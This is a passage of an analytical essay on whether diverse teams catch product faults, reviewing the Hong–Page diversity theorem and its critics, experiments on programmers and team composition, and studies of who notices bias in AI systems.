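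A product either has a given fault or it doesn't, so a team's chance of being right depends heavily on how it combines its members' judgments. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of recognising a fault. If the team acts only when a majority agrees, it catches the fault 35% of the time, less often than one reviewer working alone. If any reviewer can stop the release, it catches the fault 78% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound products, majority rule blocks about 3% of them, while letting any reviewer stop the release blocks 27%. A team that decides everything by majority could therefore miss a fault that one member recognised.

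The kind of task matters too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating a number. Ability tended to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. Product teams do both kinds of work, such as forecasting demand and writing a compression algorithm.

### Hong and Page's theorem

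The most widely cited theoretical argument for diverse teams is that variety can matter more than skill. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem and then hires either the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants chosen at random. They proved that under certain conditions the random group does better.

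In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value that everyone agrees on, and one solution is the best. A problem solver starts from some solution, searches for better ones by a fixed method and stops when the method finds no improvement. Members of a group can take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

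- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the population has a method that moves on from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

The expert group consists of the highest scorers from a large random draw of solvers, with repeats allowed. If the draw is large enough, they are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck at the same solutions. A random group of the same size, if it is also large, almost certainly includes, for every solution except the best, a solver who can improve on it. The random group therefore reaches the best solution, which the copies sometimes miss.

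Hong and Page also ran a simulation with smaller groups. They placed 2,000 solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved forward whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53, and groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.56. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random group's lead shrank to about one point.

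Individual skill hardly varied in this simulation. In the run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. Picking solvers at random therefore lost little ability, whereas a company that hired programmers at random from its applicants could lose a lot.

### Thompson's objection

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample had two solutions of equal value. Solvers could move from one to the other without getting any closer to the best, so the whole group did no better than its best member. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value, but then its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, which is nearly the theorem's conclusion.

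She illustrated the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly include the best solver at least fifty times, so the best fifty solvers from those rolls are all copies of the same one. The proof then compares a group containing everybody with one individual repeated fifty times. An employer can't hire copies of an applicant. Ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would also all paint the same wall, whereas real people would divide up the work.

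Hong and Page had already partly addressed this in 2004, when they described the identical experts as a by-product of the simplified version they published and said that in a more general version the top performers are merely similar. That weakens the complaint about identical experts, but the result still depends mostly on the assumption that somebody can always make progress. Applied to product faults, this would mean that for every remaining fault, some available person can find it. Much of the disagreement between advocates and sceptics is about whether such people exist and whether they tend to belong to the affected group.

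Thompson also argued that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation, because every solver in the simulation can get stuck at the same inferior solution. She repeated the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms, and not from diversity.

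### Later replies and simulations

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend the simulation but reject many of the conclusions others have drawn from it. In their replication with groups of nine, the random group beat the top performers on 97.6% of 1,000 randomly generated problems. They also have a good answer to the point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares step lengths position by position, so it treats solvers with steps (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they try the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups because they had a wider range of methods.

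Their main criticism is that the "best" solvers were lucky rather than expert, because the values around the circle were random and success on one problem did not predict success on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made neighbouring solutions similar in value, which let skill carry over between problems. Once this similarity passed a modest level, the top performers beat the random group, though narrowly. At one setting they scored 0.760 and the random group 0.756.

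The random group regained its lead when solvers had many more step lengths to choose from. It also did better when members searched simultaneously and then all continued from the best solution found, instead of taking turns. The top performers had the advantage when groups were small, and groups combining top performers with random members often did better than either kind alone.

These results suggest that a small team working on a familiar engineering problem should mostly want skilled people. Variety is more likely to help when many testers search in parallel for unknown faults. But searching a circle of numbers is very different from working in a product team. Grim and colleagues say the original model doesn't support the claim that gender diversity would advance science and engineering, just as their own results don't support the opposite.

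Others doubt that the model can show, even in theory, whether diversity beats ability. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega proved an opposing theorem in which the able group always finds the best solution and the diverse group sometimes fails to. His diverse group has one member who makes one solution worse, and its search ends when two members keep undoing each other's changes. Which group does better depends heavily on the assumptions, and neither theorem measures how often real teams meet them.

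In Hong and Page's model, solvers never misunderstand each other. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, added communication errors and made them more likely between solvers who differed more. Teams with varied methods still tended to do better, but the size of the gain depended on how complex the problem was, how many methods were available, how members represented the problem, and how the team worked together. A way of working that limited the damage from misunderstandings in one setting could increase it in another.

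The solvers also always agree about which solution is better, while members of a product team often don't. Suppose one version of a camera fails for 1% of light-skinned users and 10% of dark-skinned users, and another fails for 2% and 3%. If 90% of users have light skin, the first version has the lower overall failure rate, 1.9% against 2.1%. A manager who judges by the average will prefer it, while a colleague who judges by the worst-served group will prefer the other. Searching for more solutions won't resolve that disagreement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* simulated scientific research and found that groups whose members apply different standards can reach more satisfying results under some conditions.

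### From methods to demographic traits

Hong and Page wrote that their paper "focuses exclusively on functional diversity", meaning differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them, not differences in race, sex or any other demographic trait. They found it plausible that race, gender or age influences how people approach problems, but they neither assumed this in their model nor tested it. They also warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

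Page later applied the reasoning to business in *Making the Difference* and argued that organisations with diverse employees often perform best. That conclusion follows from the theorem only if differences in identity come with differences in useful methods, and those methods improve the result. Each link weakens the overall effect. For example, demographic variety in teams might have a correlation of 0.3 with variety of methods, which might in turn have a correlation of 0.3 with results. If there is no other link between demographic variety and results, their correlation is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in results.

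A demographic mix likewise doesn't guarantee that a team's errors will cancel out. Mixing men and women lowers the correlation between team members' errors only if a man's and a woman's mistakes overlap less than two men's do. Bo Cowgill and colleagues examined this question with programmers.

These arguments use the word diversity in different senses. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* classes Hong and Page's idea as egalitarian diversity, in which a group is most diverse when its members are spread evenly over the possible types. Representative diversity means matching some population. If 13% of users are Black, a team that is 13% Black is representative, but a team that is half Black has more egalitarian diversity. A proof about egalitarian diversity therefore can't show that a team should match its users.

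How an organisation distributes people with different knowledge and abilities could also matter. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated people solving problems and sharing what they found with their neighbours. Mixing people of different abilities worked best in both the short and long run. Grouping people with similar knowledge worked best in the long run, because it preserved variety across the network. If this applies to companies, spreading the few people who know a group of users well across every team may not be the best use of their knowledge.

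### The lone member

Psychologists who study work groups have an opposing theory, based on social categories. People sort themselves and others by visible traits such as sex, race and age, and tend to trust and like those in their own category more. This can split a mixed team into "us" and "them". Members may then share less information and give less weight to what they hear from the other group, so the team may fail to use the new knowledge that its differences could bring.

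When a team includes people from a minority group, it often includes only one. In the detection model with a 13% share of hires, 39% of eight-person teams have exactly one member from the group and 28% have two or more. With a 3% share, the figures are 19% and 2%. A lone member has nobody else from the group to confirm that a fault is real, and may reasonably worry about seeming difficult or becoming the group's spokesperson.

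Even when a team gets along, a fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than one everyone knows. Suppose each person on an eight-person team who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it in a meeting. The fact has a 94% chance of coming up if all eight know it, but only a 30% chance if one does. If two people know it, the chance is 51%, which is an argument for having more than one person from an affected group on a team.

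A mixed team can lose most of its advantage if members don't report the faults they see or if colleagues ignore their reports. Suppose each member from the affected group is certain to see a fault but reports it only half the time, and the team acts on only half of those reports. If the group makes up 13% of hires, the chance that an eight-person team fixes the fault falls from 67% to about 23%. The chance would be almost the same, 22%, if the group made up only 3% of hires, less than a quarter of that share, but members always reported the fault and the team always acted on it.

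### Joining the two effects

Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004), in *Work group diversity and group performance*, tried to explain why studies of diverse teams had produced inconsistent results. Their categorization-elaboration model combines the benefit of varied information with the harm of people sorting one another into social categories.

Elaboration is how a team uses what its members know. Members exchange information and views, think them through individually, report back and work out the implications together. In the model, diversity improves performance through this process, so a team whose members know different things but never discuss them gains nothing from its diversity.

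In the model, elaboration depends on the task requiring it, as a difficult design decision does but routine data entry does not. Members must also be motivated and able to do the task well. A tester who notices that a camera exposes her skin badly contributes little if the team has no time to look into the problem or lacks the skill to understand it.

People are more likely to sort colleagues into a category when it comes readily to mind, when it matches visible differences between team members, and when they expect it to matter. If all the engineers on a team are men and all the designers are women, the team divides easily into two groups. The division is less clear if both jobs include men and women.

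In the model, bias between subgroups arises mainly when one feels that the other threatens its standing or identity, so people can notice a category without becoming hostile. The bias then disrupts elaboration, which is how the harm from diversity cancels its benefit. Under the model, any kind of difference can both bring useful information and divide a team, contrary to the common idea that job-related diversity is good for teams and demographic diversity is bad.

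In a later lecture, van Knippenberg particularly emphasized how members understand their team's diversity. A team that expects to need its differences is more likely to ask about them. A manager can encourage this by telling the team which users each member knows well and why the product needs that knowledge.

The model fits the inconsistent evidence, but it has so many conditions that a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the task was too simple or that the members felt threatened. A convincing test would measure those conditions before the team starts work and predict which teams will benefit.

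Under the model, the faults that a member from the affected group is best placed to notice may be among the hardest for that person to raise. A report that a camera fails on dark skin draws attention to race and may sound to colleagues like an accusation of racism. If the team already tests its products separately for each group, the member can point to an error rate instead of relying on personal experience, and colleagues have less reason to take the report as an attack.

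## Experiments with people who write software

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested two claims in the theory of mixed teams: that people from an affected group write code that treats their group better, and that people from different groups make different mistakes. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict a person's score on a maths test from the biographical details in a job application. Each engineer then ran the program on 20,000 people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in all.

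The people and their scores came from an international survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so the researchers could check every prediction against an actual score. About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. Half of these students had no more than eight months' work experience, though 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had almost four years' work experience on average.

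A random draw put each engineer in one of four groups:

- The first group received training data with a realistic bias in who was included.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a biased sample.

The data in *Biased Programmers?* were biased against women, according to the study's registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019). The researchers also randomly varied the students' incentives. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement.

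### Biased data, reminders and advice

An engineer with no prejudice can write a biased program if the training data is skewed. Suppose that men and women both average 260 on the test, with a standard deviation of 50, but the training data leaves out half the women who scored above average. The remaining women average about 247. A program that learns from this data will tend to predict a score about 13 points lower for a woman than for an otherwise identical man.

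Cowgill and colleagues tested for this by giving each program pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's sex and comparing the predictions. A program that ignored sex would pass this test but could still underestimate women, for example by marking down occupations in which most workers are women. The researchers could use the real test scores to look for that kind of error too.

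Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. In their four-page summary, they give the size of only one effect and refer readers to a longer manuscript for the rest. About a third of the benefit of better data came from changes in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more.

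In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on seminars at MIT, Klein (2020) wrote that the result showed biased data and biased programmers both mattered, data more so. But the report's explanation, that data, effort and incentives reinforced each other, is about how hard the engineers worked, not their sex or race.

The finding that data mattered most also depends on the study's design. The researchers chose how much to skew the training data, but they didn't control how much the engineers in the sample differed. A milder skew would have made data look less important. The result is good evidence that a realistic fault in the data can matter more than the differences between the people using it, but the balance could be different on another project.

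The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Suppose several engineers' programs predict the score of a woman whose true score is 260. If their predictions average 250 with a standard deviation of 20, the average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error falls by about a third, to 325, but the programs still underestimate her score by 10 points on average.

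The technical paper helped engineers who understood it. One standard correction is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the data. In the example with half the high-scoring women left out, the engineer would count each remaining high-scoring woman twice. But most engineers didn't follow the advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the paper may also have been better engineers already, so their success doesn't show what it would do for everyone. A company that tells its staff to correct for bias should probably check whether they know how to do it.

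### Women's code and bias against women

The skewed data disadvantaged women, so comparing programs written by women and men tests the narrow form of the claim fairly directly. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers.

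However, the women in the experiment had little opportunity to use what they knew. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga objected to the disguised variable names, which matter especially here because a woman can't apply her knowledge of women's careers if she doesn't know which column records occupation. The women also never met the people whose scores they were predicting, and a wrong prediction about a stranger is much harder to notice than a camera that won't follow your own face.

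The researchers also decided what to test, and they measured bias separately for women after the engineers had handed in their work. In a company, somebody on the product team has to think of that test and argue for the time to run it. If representation helps mainly at that stage, this experiment would have missed the effect.

The comparison between engineers is less precise than the number of predictions suggests. About 29% of the engineers, or roughly 116, were women. By the usual formula, comparing them with the men would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in how biased their programs were. Only about 5%, or 20 engineers, were Black or Latino. For them, a difference would have to be more than 0.6 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, so the study could have missed even a moderately large one.

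Engineers' sex, unlike their training data, was not randomly assigned. Women who take a machine learning course may differ from the men in it in mathematical training, work experience or interest in the subject. Such differences could hide a real advantage of representation or create the appearance of one. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of changing an engineer's data than about the effect of replacing a man with a woman.

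### Averaging men's and women's predictions

The experiment's best evidence for mixed teams is that averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging two men's. Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar prediction errors. The pattern was clearest for sex, and two men's errors were more likely to be correlated with each other. In a mixed pair, the woman's program added information that was "equally predictive but uncorrelated".

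The strong form of the claim depends on errors cancelling in this way, and the experiment is valuable because it measured this in real programs. The benefit it supports, though, differs from the one campaigners usually have in mind. Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares, and women's programs were no less biased than men's. Mixing them could therefore have made the predictions better overall without reducing women's disadvantage.

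Press coverage confused these two results. Judging by its web address, VentureBeat's article on the experiment originally claimed that white men were the worst at reducing bias. VentureBeat then corrected the headline and text for misinterpreting the findings. The corrected article still concludes that diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases", although the study found that mixing the sexes improved accuracy and did not find that women's code was less biased.

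The gain may also be small in practice. A job application can't perfectly predict a maths score, and every program shares the resulting error. Suppose a program's average squared error is 100, of which 80 is this shared error and 20 comes from the engineer's own choices. Averaging two men's predictions would reduce the total to 93 if the errors from their choices had a correlation of 0.3, and averaging a man's and a woman's would reduce it to 90 if theirs were uncorrelated. The mixed pair's error would be about 3% lower than the two men's, and both pairs would do better than a single engineer. The summary gives neither the actual correlation nor the gain.

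The researchers formed these teams afterwards, by averaging programs that engineers had written alone. Real colleagues talk, copy each other's methods and usually ship one program instead of two. If a man and a woman agree on an approach at the start, much of the difference between their errors could disappear. A company could still apply the result directly by having engineers build models separately and then averaging them, but one engineer might get a similar benefit by training two different kinds of model.

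Another reason to want a replication is that the public registration includes a plan to compare men's code with that of other engineers but doesn't mention correlated errors. Researchers who look for several patterns are more likely to find one by chance, so a result they announced in advance deserves more confidence than one they may have found later. Cowgill's CV (2026) still lists the experiment as a 2020 conference paper and doesn't list a longer version under review. The averaging result is promising, but a company shouldn't plan its hiring around it yet.

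### Programmers who had to work together

Averaging finished predictions doesn't require people to communicate. When teammates have to work together, communication problems could cancel the benefit of a mixed team. Lyons (2016), in *Team Production in International Labor Markets*, measured the effect of such problems in a field experiment on oDesk, a website for hiring freelancers now called Upwork. In 2013, she hired 324 programmers from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and randomly assigned them to 162 pairs. The programmers didn't know they were in a study.

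Each pair had to add three features to a website. One feature needed the programming language JavaScript, one needed PHP and one needed both. Lyons hired one person in each pair for JavaScript and the other for PHP. In half the pairs, the partners came from the same country, and in the other half they came from different countries. Within each half, some pairs worked in a shared online room, where partners could chat and see each other's progress, while the others worked separately without knowing who their partner was. Everyone could communicate in English.

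The table shows the average number of features that each kind of pair completed, before any statistical adjustment.

| Pair | Worked separately | Worked as a team |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Different countries | 1.15 | 0.80 |

Pairs of programmers from the same country did better when they worked as a team than when they worked separately, while pairs from different countries did worse. If teamwork made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large about 4% of the time for same-country pairs and 3% for mixed pairs. After adjusting for the programmers' experience, countries and other characteristics, Lyons estimated that teamwork raised output by 30% in same-country pairs and cut it by 33% in mixed pairs. When they worked separately, mixed pairs did at least as well as same-country pairs, so weaker programmers don't explain the mixed teams' poor results.

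This design is unusually good because it separates the effect of having different people from the effect of making them collaborate. An ordinary comparison of teams would have shown that mixed teams completed 0.80 features and uniform teams 1.35, but not that the same kinds of people did well when they worked alone.

Lyons thinks the most likely cause was communication. Members of mixed teams were less accurate in reporting which features they had finished, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. In the 16 conversations she could partly observe, mixed teams typed 111 words on average and same-country teams typed 63. Both kinds of team put in about the same effort at first, measured by mouse and keyboard activity, but the mixed teams' effort fell behind about halfway through the job.

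She found no sign that the programmers disliked working with foreigners. In a survey afterwards, members of mixed teams were no less willing to work with the same partner again. The result also held when she left out every pair with a Pakistani member, so tension between India and Pakistan can't explain it. Members of mixed teams seem not to have realised they had done badly, which is another reason to be wary of studies that ask teams to rate themselves.

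Teamwork reduced the output of mixed pairs most when the partners had different skills. The estimated loss was about 0.6 features if one partner lacked a programming language that the other knew. If their skills overlapped, it was about 0.2 features and could easily have been chance. Lyons suggests that a shared skill partly makes up for the difficulty of communicating. This matters for product teams, because a designer and an engineer from different backgrounds differ in skills as well.

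These results count against the idea that mixed teams automatically work better, but they probably exaggerate how much worse an established mixed team would do. The programmers were strangers working remotely. They had eight paid hours within about a day and no manager to help them coordinate. Colleagues who work together for a year have much longer to learn to understand each other. The experiment also compared nationalities, and a mix of sexes or races within one country may cause less difficulty, or a different kind.

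Lyons counted completed features but did not measure how well they worked for different users. Her mixed teams could have been better at spotting a fault that affected one country's users, but the task contained no such fault. A company might accept slower work from a mixed team if it caught more faults, and an experiment would have to measure both speed and faults caught to show whether that was worthwhile.

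### Choosing features for a loan system

Some faults begin when a team decides what to build, before anyone writes code. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied that stage in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, with 27 pairs of software engineering students. Each pair spent about an hour ranking 24 proposed features for an AI system that would assess credit risk and approve loans at a fictional bank.

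Three outside reviewers had already sorted the features into eight that promoted fairness, eight that risked unfairness and eight that were neutral. One feature would give extra scrutiny to applicants from low-income neighbourhoods, and another would consider other kinds of evidence for customers with little credit history. The students scored each feature from 1 (very low priority or do not implement) to 4 (high priority) without seeing the reviewers' categories.

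In 13 of the pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQ, and in the other 14 both identified as heterosexual. The table shows the averages for each kind of pair. A pair made an error when it gave the lowest score to a fairness-promoting feature or the highest score to a risky one.

| Average per pair | With an LGBTQ member | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
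| Risky features given the lowest score, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair decisions in total, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Magalhães and colleagues concluded that diverse pairs were more aware of fairness, mostly because they rejected more of the risky features. But these pairs also gave top priority to fewer of the features that promote fairness, and the two differences nearly cancel out. Overall, diverse pairs led by 0.42 of a decision per pair. The pairs with an LGBTQ member made 208 ratings of the relevant features, and changing six of them would have erased the lead.

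The advantage in errors is even less certain, because the published averages are slightly inconsistent. Every fairness-promoting or risky feature had to receive a top, middle or bottom score. Subtracting the fair decisions and the middle scores from the total of 16 leaves 2.23 errors for pairs with an LGBTQ member and 2.21 for the others. By that calculation, pairs with an LGBTQ member had no advantage. The discrepancy is only about one rating in each group, but that is enough to matter because the reported difference is so small.

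Magalhães and colleagues describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", but they ran no significance tests because they considered the sample too small. By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.42 between groups of 13 and 14 pairs would be significant only if the pairs' totals had a standard deviation of no more than about half a decision. If each rating were independent and followed the averages in the table, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.8. A study would then need around 290 pairs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 0.42.

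The gap in rejecting risky features was larger, at almost one feature per pair. On the same assumption, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and probably more often in reality, since some pairs are stricter than others. It is also the most favourable of several comparisons. The result justifies a larger experiment on how teams reject features, but it isn't enough to conclude that diversity had an effect.

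The way the researchers formed the groups also makes the gap hard to interpret. They paired students at random and then collected anonymous information about gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and social background. They chose sexual orientation for the analysis only afterwards, because it divided the pairs into two groups of similar size. That is understandable, and asking students about their sexuality in advance would have raised ethical problems. But the random pairing did not assign anyone's sexual orientation, and the two groups could also have differed in sex, race or political views, any of which could have produced the gap.

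Calling the pairs "diverse" is also misleading, because the researchers used the term for any pair with at least one LGBTQ member, so two gay men would have counted. The study is therefore closer to a test of representation than of variety. No students worked alone, so it also can't show whether a pair did anything its LGBTQ member wouldn't have done alone. It tests representation only indirectly, because the published examples concern income and credit history, not the treatment of LGBTQ customers.

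The students' written reasons fit the researchers' interpretation better than their scores do. Pairs with an LGBTQ member mentioned inclusion and discrimination more explicitly, while the others wrote more about profit, project goals and legal limits. But one pair with an LGBTQ member also wrote about increasing the bank's profit, and four of the other pairs declined to comment. The groups may have thought about the task differently, but any difference had little effect on their total scores.

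User personas, which are short profiles of imaginary users, may be a simpler way for companies to influence such decisions, since a team of any make-up can write them. Bimpe Ayoola and others reported in 2025 that personas led developers to give antisocial features lower priority, and Magalhães and colleagues based their task on that experiment. Comparing personas with real representation in the same experiment would be useful, because a persona can only contain what its author already knows.

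Supporting the title's claim that diversity "promotes" fairness would require a study that sets the comparison in advance, uses far more pairs and rules out other differences between the pairs. Having the teams build the system would also help, because a bank may keep a profitable feature despite its low score on a planning sheet.

### How engineers judge other people's code

A team member who notices a fault still has to persuade colleagues, so recent experiments on how programmers are evaluated are relevant. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025), in *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, used 60,000 mock interviews on a platform for software engineers. Evaluators rated the quality of women's code 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for an objective measure of quality. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average woman's rating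 would be at about the 45th percentile of men's ratings.

That gap is small for one rating, though it could add up over a career. Giving evaluators an automated measure of performance did not reduce it. When evaluators judged code without any live interaction, there was no gap between men and women, whether or not the evaluation was blind. Written bug reports may also avoid the gap, since a colleague can assess them without a conversation. But an interview is quite different from a product meeting, and the experiment did not test how engineers respond to a report that a product fails for one group.

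To test whether colleagues take a fault less seriously when the person reporting it belongs to the affected group, researchers could show many engineers the same report and change only the name and photograph of the person who filed it. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), from CAMO, a research centre at the University of Hong Kong, describes an experiment that used a similar design to study attitudes to AI. In that experiment, 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code after reading that its author had written it either with or without help from AI.

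AI also changes what the older results mean for a company today. The engineers Cowgill and colleagues studied wrote their own programs in 2019, so men and women could make different mistakes. If a man and a woman now give the same instructions to the same AI model, they may get nearly the same program with the same errors, and averaging their work would then gain little. Their backgrounds could still influence the instructions they write, the data they provide and the tests they ask for, all choices that Cowgill and colleagues made for their engineers.

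An experiment on this would give engineers from different groups the same AI model and a loosely worded brief, let them choose the data and tests, and measure how well each product works for each group of users. It could also randomly assign some engineers a checklist that requires testing by user group. If the checklist closed the gaps for everyone, the engineers' backgrounds would matter less. If engineers from the affected group still found faults that the checklist missed, that would be strong evidence for the narrow form of the claim.

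## Experiments on who notices bias in a system's output

Advocates of representation mostly claim that affected people notice faults, not that they write better code. Researchers can test this fairly directly by showing people a finished system and asking what is wrong with it.

Studies of who notices bias often combine three outcomes: noticing a fault, judging it serious and being right about it. A group can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose one group flags 80% of faulty systems and 60% of sound ones, while another flags 50% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones. The first group catches more faults, but if half of all systems are faulty, only 57% of its flags are correct, compared with 83% of the second group's. A study that used only faulty systems would make the first group look better because it would leave out the false alarms.

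### Happy white faces and unhappy Black ones

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether lay people recognise skewed training data. In three online experiments, 769 people looked at a prototype AI system for reading facial expressions and a sample of its supposed training photographs.

According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the researchers made 12 versions of the system. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some racial groups were missing; for instance, both categories showed only white faces. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of photographs: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.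 The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. They had chosen the photographs and knew which sets were skewed, so they could tell whether a participant's suspicion was correct.

Most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments. At a 2024 conference, Chen had reported similarly that people judged a set of happy white and unhappy Black faces to be just as biased as a balanced set (Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*). People relied on the system's performance, and perceived bias once it misread Black faces while reading white ones correctly. Sundar says in Rogers's *PSU study* that even then, many attributed the errors to a one-off failure.

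Black participants were more likely than white ones to perceive bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have noticed an insulting pattern more easily than the absence of a group. This is a problem for the narrow form of the claim, because Huber and colleagues found that leaving a group out of the training images can greatly increase a product's errors on that group.

The experiment may have been too small to detect other differences. If the researchers spread participants evenly over the 12 versions, about 64 people saw each version, so about 32 Black and 32 white people saw each set in the third experiment. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for Black participants on the all-white set.

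Engineers should be better at noticing bias than these participants, since they know that a model can learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. A short explanation may not give other colleagues the same understanding. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) found in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* that telling people that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change their views.

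Chen's own experience fits her results. In Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, she says that AI systems have failed to recognise her face and speech, probably because she is an Asian woman, and that she often realises a system is biased only after it fails on her. This supports having affected people try the product more than it supports having them review its training data.

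### Looking for faults on purpose

Researchers became interested in users as testers after users found faults that specialists had missed. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes 15 such cases. In one, a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter users suspected that the site's own software for cropping pictures favoured white faces, and they tested it with other photographs. Madland got involved because of a problem that affected his colleague, not him. These cases are all successes, so they can't show how often users look for faults and miss them.

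In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people of varied race, sex and sexual orientation to look for bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next two weeks, 22 of them kept diaries of potentially harmful behaviour by any online system. They filed 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching.

Eleven participants drew on their own identity, 11 on people they knew, and 12 on news, films or other media. One plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" showed little variety in body size. But a 46-year-old remembered a young cousin who thought grandmothers didn't have boyfriends, and then objected that results for romantic couples left out the elderly. Identity was therefore one source of ideas among several, and a colleague with a different identity might have had some of the same ideas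 from people they knew or from media.

It is much less clear how many of the reports were right. Only 77 described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. Participants earned $5 for each of their first six reports, whether or not it was correct, and ten said they found it hard to know whether a bias was really there. Participants also disagreed. After searching for "beautiful woman", one concluded that every race was represented, while others complained about the lack of racial diversity.

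People don't automatically draw on their identity when looking for bias either. In a pilot for *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 11 people tested Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Most didn't use their own identity or experience until the researchers told them to.

In the main study, 45 students tested the same system with a tool that could show the results of two descriptions side by side. Of their 164 reports, 74% compared different descriptions. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. As with the HP webcam, the comparison revealed the fault. Belonging to the affected group hadn't been enough for the student to notice it, though it may have been why the student thought to compare the two.

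The tool also showed examples of bias from earlier audits. Students who looked at more examples filed more reports for each description they tried (r = 0.77). This doesn't prove the examples helped, because keen students may have done more of both, and some reports were close variations on the examples. The tool also listed groups that other students had neglected, which led the student from Pakistan to look for harms to disabled people, who were on the list. Without more guidance of this kind, people may keep returning to familiar subjects, since race and gender made up 69% of the labels that students gave to affected groups.

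Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited only members of an affected group. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chat system to produce harmful statements about such graduates. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

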